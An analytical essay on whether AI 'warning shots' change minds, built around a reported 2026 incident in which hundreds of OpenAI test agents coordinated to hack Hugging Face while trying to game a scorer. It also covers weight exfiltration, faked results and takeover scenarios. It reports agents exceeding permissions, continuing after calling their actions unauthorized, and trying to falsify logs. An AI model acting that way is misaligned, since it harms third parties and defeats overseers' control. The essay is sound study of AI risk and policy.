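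These cases fit a 2025 argument by the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. She thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, and only if they can recognize it quickly and it points to something they can do. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients to reduce cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has stopped paying attention.

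Her own warning was ChatGPT. She knew enough about language to be shocked that a computer could hold a conversation, and she left her job in another field. This also shows how much a reaction can depend on a person's background. The theory is hard to test, because its defenders can always say the public wasn't prepared when an event fails to persuade. It is still sound practical advice, because campaigners can explain what a disaster would mean before one happens, even though they can't control when that is.

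### Eight conditions for a warning that works

In a 2026 framework, researchers who want to halt work on more capable AI break the problem into eight conditions. They apply these to several imagined events, including a cyberattack that uses AI to cut off an essential service.

| Condition | What it requires | The cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Good: hackers have hit such services before, and AI agents can now do much of the work |
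| Timely | There is still time to prevent the larger danger | Good: today's systems could already contribute |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Good, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Doubtful: attacks may get worse gradually |
| Unexpected | The audience had not already predicted it | Doubtful: experts and films have warned of it for years |
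| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was materially involved | Fairly good: an AI company's records or the speed of the attack may show it |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Poor: they may want more AI for defense |
| Response available | A ready policy has well-placed supporters | Not assessed, as it depends little on the event |

Lines at gas stations did more than technical skill to make the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline memorable. Criminals attacked the billing systems of the company, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers lined up for gasoline and the White House got involved. By contrast, few people outside the security world remember the 2015 attack in which hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours.

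The expectation of a public backlash is the weakest point in the case that a near miss can persuade people. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that hackers had used Claude to run most of an operation, it argued that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defense. That may well be true, and it turns the incident into a reason to build better models. If a hostile state were behind an attack, the public would probably be angry at that state.

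The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning that brings an adequate response. Their eight conditions make this seem more certain than it is. If an event had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all eight only about 17 percent of the time. But the conditions aren't independent. A sudden event is more likely to be visceral, for example, so the chance of meeting all eight would be higher. There may also be many events, and only one has to meet all the conditions.

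The requirement that a warning shot be surprising seems to conflict with the advice to prepare the public, because people who have heard a prediction many times are less surprised when it comes true. Sputnik suggests that people can be both prepared and surprised, since Americans had the facts beforehand and were still shocked when the satellite passed overhead.

### Naming the evidence in advance

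If calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion drawn from what people observe, they could agree in advance on which observations would count. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* asks what would make more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. One commenter suggested a model caught copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside its developer's control. The model would have to get around security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. For this commenter, an AI talking about escape when prompted wouldn't be enough. Another commenter wanted politicians and military leaders to agree beforehand that a particular event would call for action.

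*Preparing for a warning shot* argues for doing this early because people who decide before they know which company or model will be involved have less chance to bend the standard to suit themselves. The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Amodei names no event that would count, so his statement is close to the promise Gwern complains about.

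*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that officials escalate at once, before anyone confirms harm, if a model's weights leave its developer's systems or the developer loses control of the model. For other incidents, officials would decide whether to judge the event alone or as part of a pattern, which is a sensible guard against dismissing incidents one at a time.

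Naming the evidence does break Gwern's circle, because an outsider can check whether weights left a building, but early cases will still look silly. Suppose a model copies its weights during a test, but only to another of the company's own machines, after a tester told it to pursue its goal at any cost. The company could accurately say that the test invited the behavior and nothing got out. The agreement would have to specify in advance whether laboratory tests count, what instructions the model may have had and how far the copy must travel. A loose rule will catch harmless cases and people will learn to ignore it, while a strict one may catch nothing until it is too late. When asked what would change their mind, one researcher said an AI taking control of a data center, which the post's author thought would probably come too late.

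Different audiences would also need different evidence. In a related discussion, one participant warned that US security officials might hear about copied weights and think only that something odd had happened and the company had fixed it, whereas an AI that designed a new weapon would worry them more. Another suggested using a practice those officials already follow, in which intelligence agencies tell the president which signs would point to a danger and then report when those signs appear. A third proposed letting a caught model believe that it had escaped, to see what it did next. If it then tried to make a biological weapon, it would be very hard to call the escape a bug, though skeptics could still object that the setup was artificial.

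The forum post cites some evidence on how far specific events would move skeptics. A study by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and said they would raise it to 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A tenfold increase is a strong response to one piece of evidence, although the post's author finds it discouraging. The result is low only because the skeptics started from a low estimate.

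The skeptics moved less, to 0.25 percent, when asked about a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. A forecaster could take such a warning completely seriously and still barely change the estimate, because the disasters would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also make governments act, which would lower the risk. The worried participants said the disasters would make them *less* pessimistic, apparently because they expected governments to respond.

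## The Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a test of the prediction

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult exercises, and intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox. About 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

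The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without naming a culprit. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when agents had also broken into its own systems. It publicly took responsibility two days later. The attack forced Hugging Face into an emergency response but did no major damage, so it counts as a near miss.

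The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents already had a way to produce correct answers but believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scoring program. The program made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

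This looks like the o1-preview episode on a much larger scale. In both cases a model couldn't solve an exercise as designed and found a way around it, so anyone who accepted the deflationary explanation in 2024 could use it again. But nothing suggests that o1-preview disobeyed an instruction, whereas some of the 2026 agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few others refused to take part. Alexander's list of danger signs from 2010 had left out the condition that an AI act outside its instructions and toward a goal of its own. The 2026 agents did act outside their instructions. Whether they had a goal of their own is less clear, because most of them were still trying to pass the test, though some set their own tasks aside to help the group.

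### The people it alarmed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It had a motive to describe it that way, since a warning to the world sounds less like one company's failure. But OpenAI also published facts that embarrassed it. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and the agents soon had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

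This was at least partly a simpler failure than the normalization of deviance it resembles. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI, so they couldn't have explained it away.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was another of the outside investigators. Her Twitter discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky appears in the 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten. She called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer file. In the July incident, hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some worked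 on ways to falsify the records of their actions.

Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within about six months. They could then draw newer models into it while the company handed over more of its work to AI. She fears there will be no later warning, because future agents may be better at hiding their actions and companies may cover up the problem without solving it.

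Her "50%" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. She had also warned about such scenarios for years, so her alarm doesn't show that the incident persuaded any skeptics. Her account of her own mistakes is better evidence, because it shows that people who expect trouble can still learn that it has taken a worse form than they thought. She began the investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted the answer key, and both assumptions were wrong.

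Some of the alarm came from OpenAI's competitors. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said the right response was to "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, worried that AI systems may be better at coordinating than humans and much faster.

### The people it did not alarm

In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Alderson had the impression that most commenters in the first days suspected the incident was a marketing stunt, and gave good reasons to doubt that it was one. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said anything, and hadn't named OpenAI. It was also hard to see what a company would gain from headlines about a dangerous AI escaping its lab. The outside investigation made the theory even less plausible, though the investigators saw only what OpenAI let them see over six days.

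Alderson wasn't very surprised by the incident either. OpenAI had told the models to hack, switched off the usual safeguards and probably let them use enormous amounts of computing power. Alderson called the setup slightly artificial but thought this also made it a preview of what would soon happen elsewhere.

After the August reports, other commentators said that the behavior was what one should expect from models trained to raise their scores. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he had expected it too, and that this was no comfort. The fact that an event was predictable does not mean the next one will be harmless, and if ordinary training produces this behavior, there will probably be more of it.

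The economics blogger Nicholas Decker offers a more substantial reason for calm in his criticism of *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Decker thinks alignment resembles aviation safety. Engineers make flying safer without a grand theory of why airplanes crash. When they find metal fatigue in an engine, they require inspections and move on to the next fault. They also test for problems before they cause a crash. He expects the same approach to work for AI.

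Alexander replied with a thought experiment in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons enslave him. They beat him when he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he learns to behave. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give them superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, they say that beatings have worked so far and that they will deal with new problems as they appear. Alexander asked Decker whether this approach would work on him.

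The story assumes that an AI would have something like a slave's wish to be free, which an airplane lacks. Alexander uses the Hugging Face incident to support that assumption, pointing out that airplanes in a wind tunnel don't form a secret society to undermine the test. He also worries that the patches may teach models to avoid getting caught, if developers reward models for succeeding at impossible tasks and punish them only when they are caught cheating.

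He writes that two points slightly reduce the incident's value as evidence. In a footnote he cites research suggesting that bad behavior learned in this kind of training doesn't immediately spread to other settings, and he adds that AI companies seem committed to removing impossible tasks from their tests. He says anyone who thought that AIs could not be misaligned or lacked the necessary abilities should still learn from the incident. He also notes that the agents took few steps to hide from humans and never discussed copying themselves to unmonitored computers.

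OpenAI's response gives both men some support. Most of it is the kind of patching Decker describes: stronger sandboxes, more monitoring, and training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken. Some patches seem to work well. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called relying on secure testing environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The disagreement is about whether the new training changes those motives or only the behavior that monitors can see, and we can't tell which from a fall in the rate of break-ins.

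### Attention, opinion and action

News coverage of an incident may not change anyone's mind, and even people who change their minds may not act. The Hugging Face incident did eventually get attention. At the end of August, Mowshowitz complained that most news organizations had covered the new findings in short, low-key articles. On 10 September, CBS News published a long report on the incident, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026).

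The effect on public opinion is much harder to see. The polling company YouGov has asked Americans for years how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure rose during part of 2025 but was back down to 45 percent in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov 2026). By mid-September it was about half, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such risks.

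That rise of about five points could be due to chance. The April poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5.4 points.

The timing of the polls also makes it hard to credit the incident with raising public concern. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll taken after warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise followed a week of warnings. The polls can't separate the effect of what the agents did in July from the effect of what people said about AI in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also reported that, since 2023, concern had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but gone from 45 to 44 percent among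 conservatives. If fear of runaway agents were the main cause, concern would probably have risen among conservatives too.

Other September polls found wide support for caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But a Quinnipiac professor noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt others, which is not what happened in July. Quinnipiac had already found opinion of AI souring in March, months before the incident.

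Disbelief in the danger may not have been the obstacle to action. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken about six weeks before the attack. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters polled named AI as one of their top two issues. Asking voters again about their top issues would be a better test of the incident's effect than asking again whether they are concerned.

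On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to build the tools to slow the automated development of AI. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Many of the signers had worried about AI for years, and a letter with so many names from rival firms was probably in preparation before the disclosure. Some investors dismissed the talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to get regulations that would protect them from competitors.

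OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August, and the company said the work had delayed its research at significant cost. It had also locked away the model most responsible for the attack. The incident wasn't the only reason, since OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model.

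Later calls for restraint are weaker evidence, because a company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by pausing its own training. 80,000 Hours reports that on 12 September Amodei published an essay that was also called "Pacing the Frontier". He argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make more capable models, and Sam Altman agreed.

Thirty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and Casar later called the answers "insufficient". On 3 September he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that cited the incident. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator set safety rules. A week later Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. 80,000 Hours lists these events in a timeline that runs to mid-September and includes no enacted law.

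### The incidents at other companies

If people get used to alarming behavior, later incidents should draw less alarm than the first. Several soon followed. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration at an outside firm that ran the tests. Days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of its 122 test runs. 80,000 Hours also mentions later reports of agents attacking a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, without significant damage.

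These cases do seem to have provoked less reaction than OpenAI's. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced cited OpenAI's incident, and Hawley investigated OpenAI. But the weaker reaction isn't good evidence of habituation, because the other incidents were also smaller, and none is known to have involved hundreds of agents cooperating for days. A fair test would need a second incident as serious as the first.

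The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues more convincingly that people had been ignoring such events, using an example from before July. The security company Dragos reported in May that human attackers had used Claude to break into a large Mexican water utility. Claude identified the equipment that runs the waterworks as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in, though the attackers had not set out to reach it. The essay expresses surprise that the Hugging Face attack surprised anyone.

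After July, though, people began to count incidents together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. In early September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki in May and June. Coming to light after the attack, the edits looked like an earlier episode of the same problem, though in another year they might have passed as a strange case of vandalism.

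### The eight conditions applied

The incident clearly meets three of the eight conditions for a warning that works.

| Condition | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened, and METR has recorded dozens of lesser cases |
| Timely | Pass | There was no lasting damage, and OpenAI could still halt its training |
| Visceral | Fail | Nobody was hurt, and no essential service stopped |
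| Sudden | Fail | The facts came out in stages between mid-July and September |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | The details surprised even Cotra, but other commentators said they had expected such behavior |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, and outside researchers studied the records |
| Backlash | Uncertain | Some politicians want a pause, but over 100 companies called for better defenses against AI cyberattacks |
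| Response available | Uncertain | A bill exists, but the July letter asked the government to build tools for slowing AI that it did not yet have |

Meeting the first condition means little, since any event that has happened was possible. The incident was neither visceral nor sudden, which helps explain why the polls moved so little. Yet OpenAI still halted expensive work after it. The conditions seem to describe what it takes to change the minds of a large public. OpenAI's managers could read the agents' messages for themselves, so they didn't need a disruption as visible as lines at gas stations to convince them.

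### What the reactions do to the two readings

OpenAI's pause is direct evidence against the strong reading. The company's leaders are among the people who would have to act, and they gave up time and money after an incident that fell far short of catastrophe. Someone could reply that only a lasting halt, or one that binds every company, should count. That standard is reasonable if they set it before the incident, but adopting it afterward is moving the goalposts.

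The strong reading fits the evidence better as a claim about governments, which by mid-September had responded with only questions, an investigation and a bill. But two months is a short time for governments to act. Even the ozone treaty, which was agreed quickly, came two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

The weak reading was partly right. People explained the incident away as a stunt, a badly built test or the predictable result of training. The industry's joint call for better cyber defense also resembles the future Alexander imagined in 2024, in which escaping AIs are "just another problem for the cybersecurity people". But he was wrong that nothing would ever seem scary once a real AI had done it. Many people who understood the incident well found it scary, and he now uses it to argue that AI is dangerous.

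He was closer to the truth about red lines. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a rule under which OpenAI's loss of control would have obliged officials to act in July. Because no rule had been agreed, people spent the following weeks arguing about what kind of event it had been.
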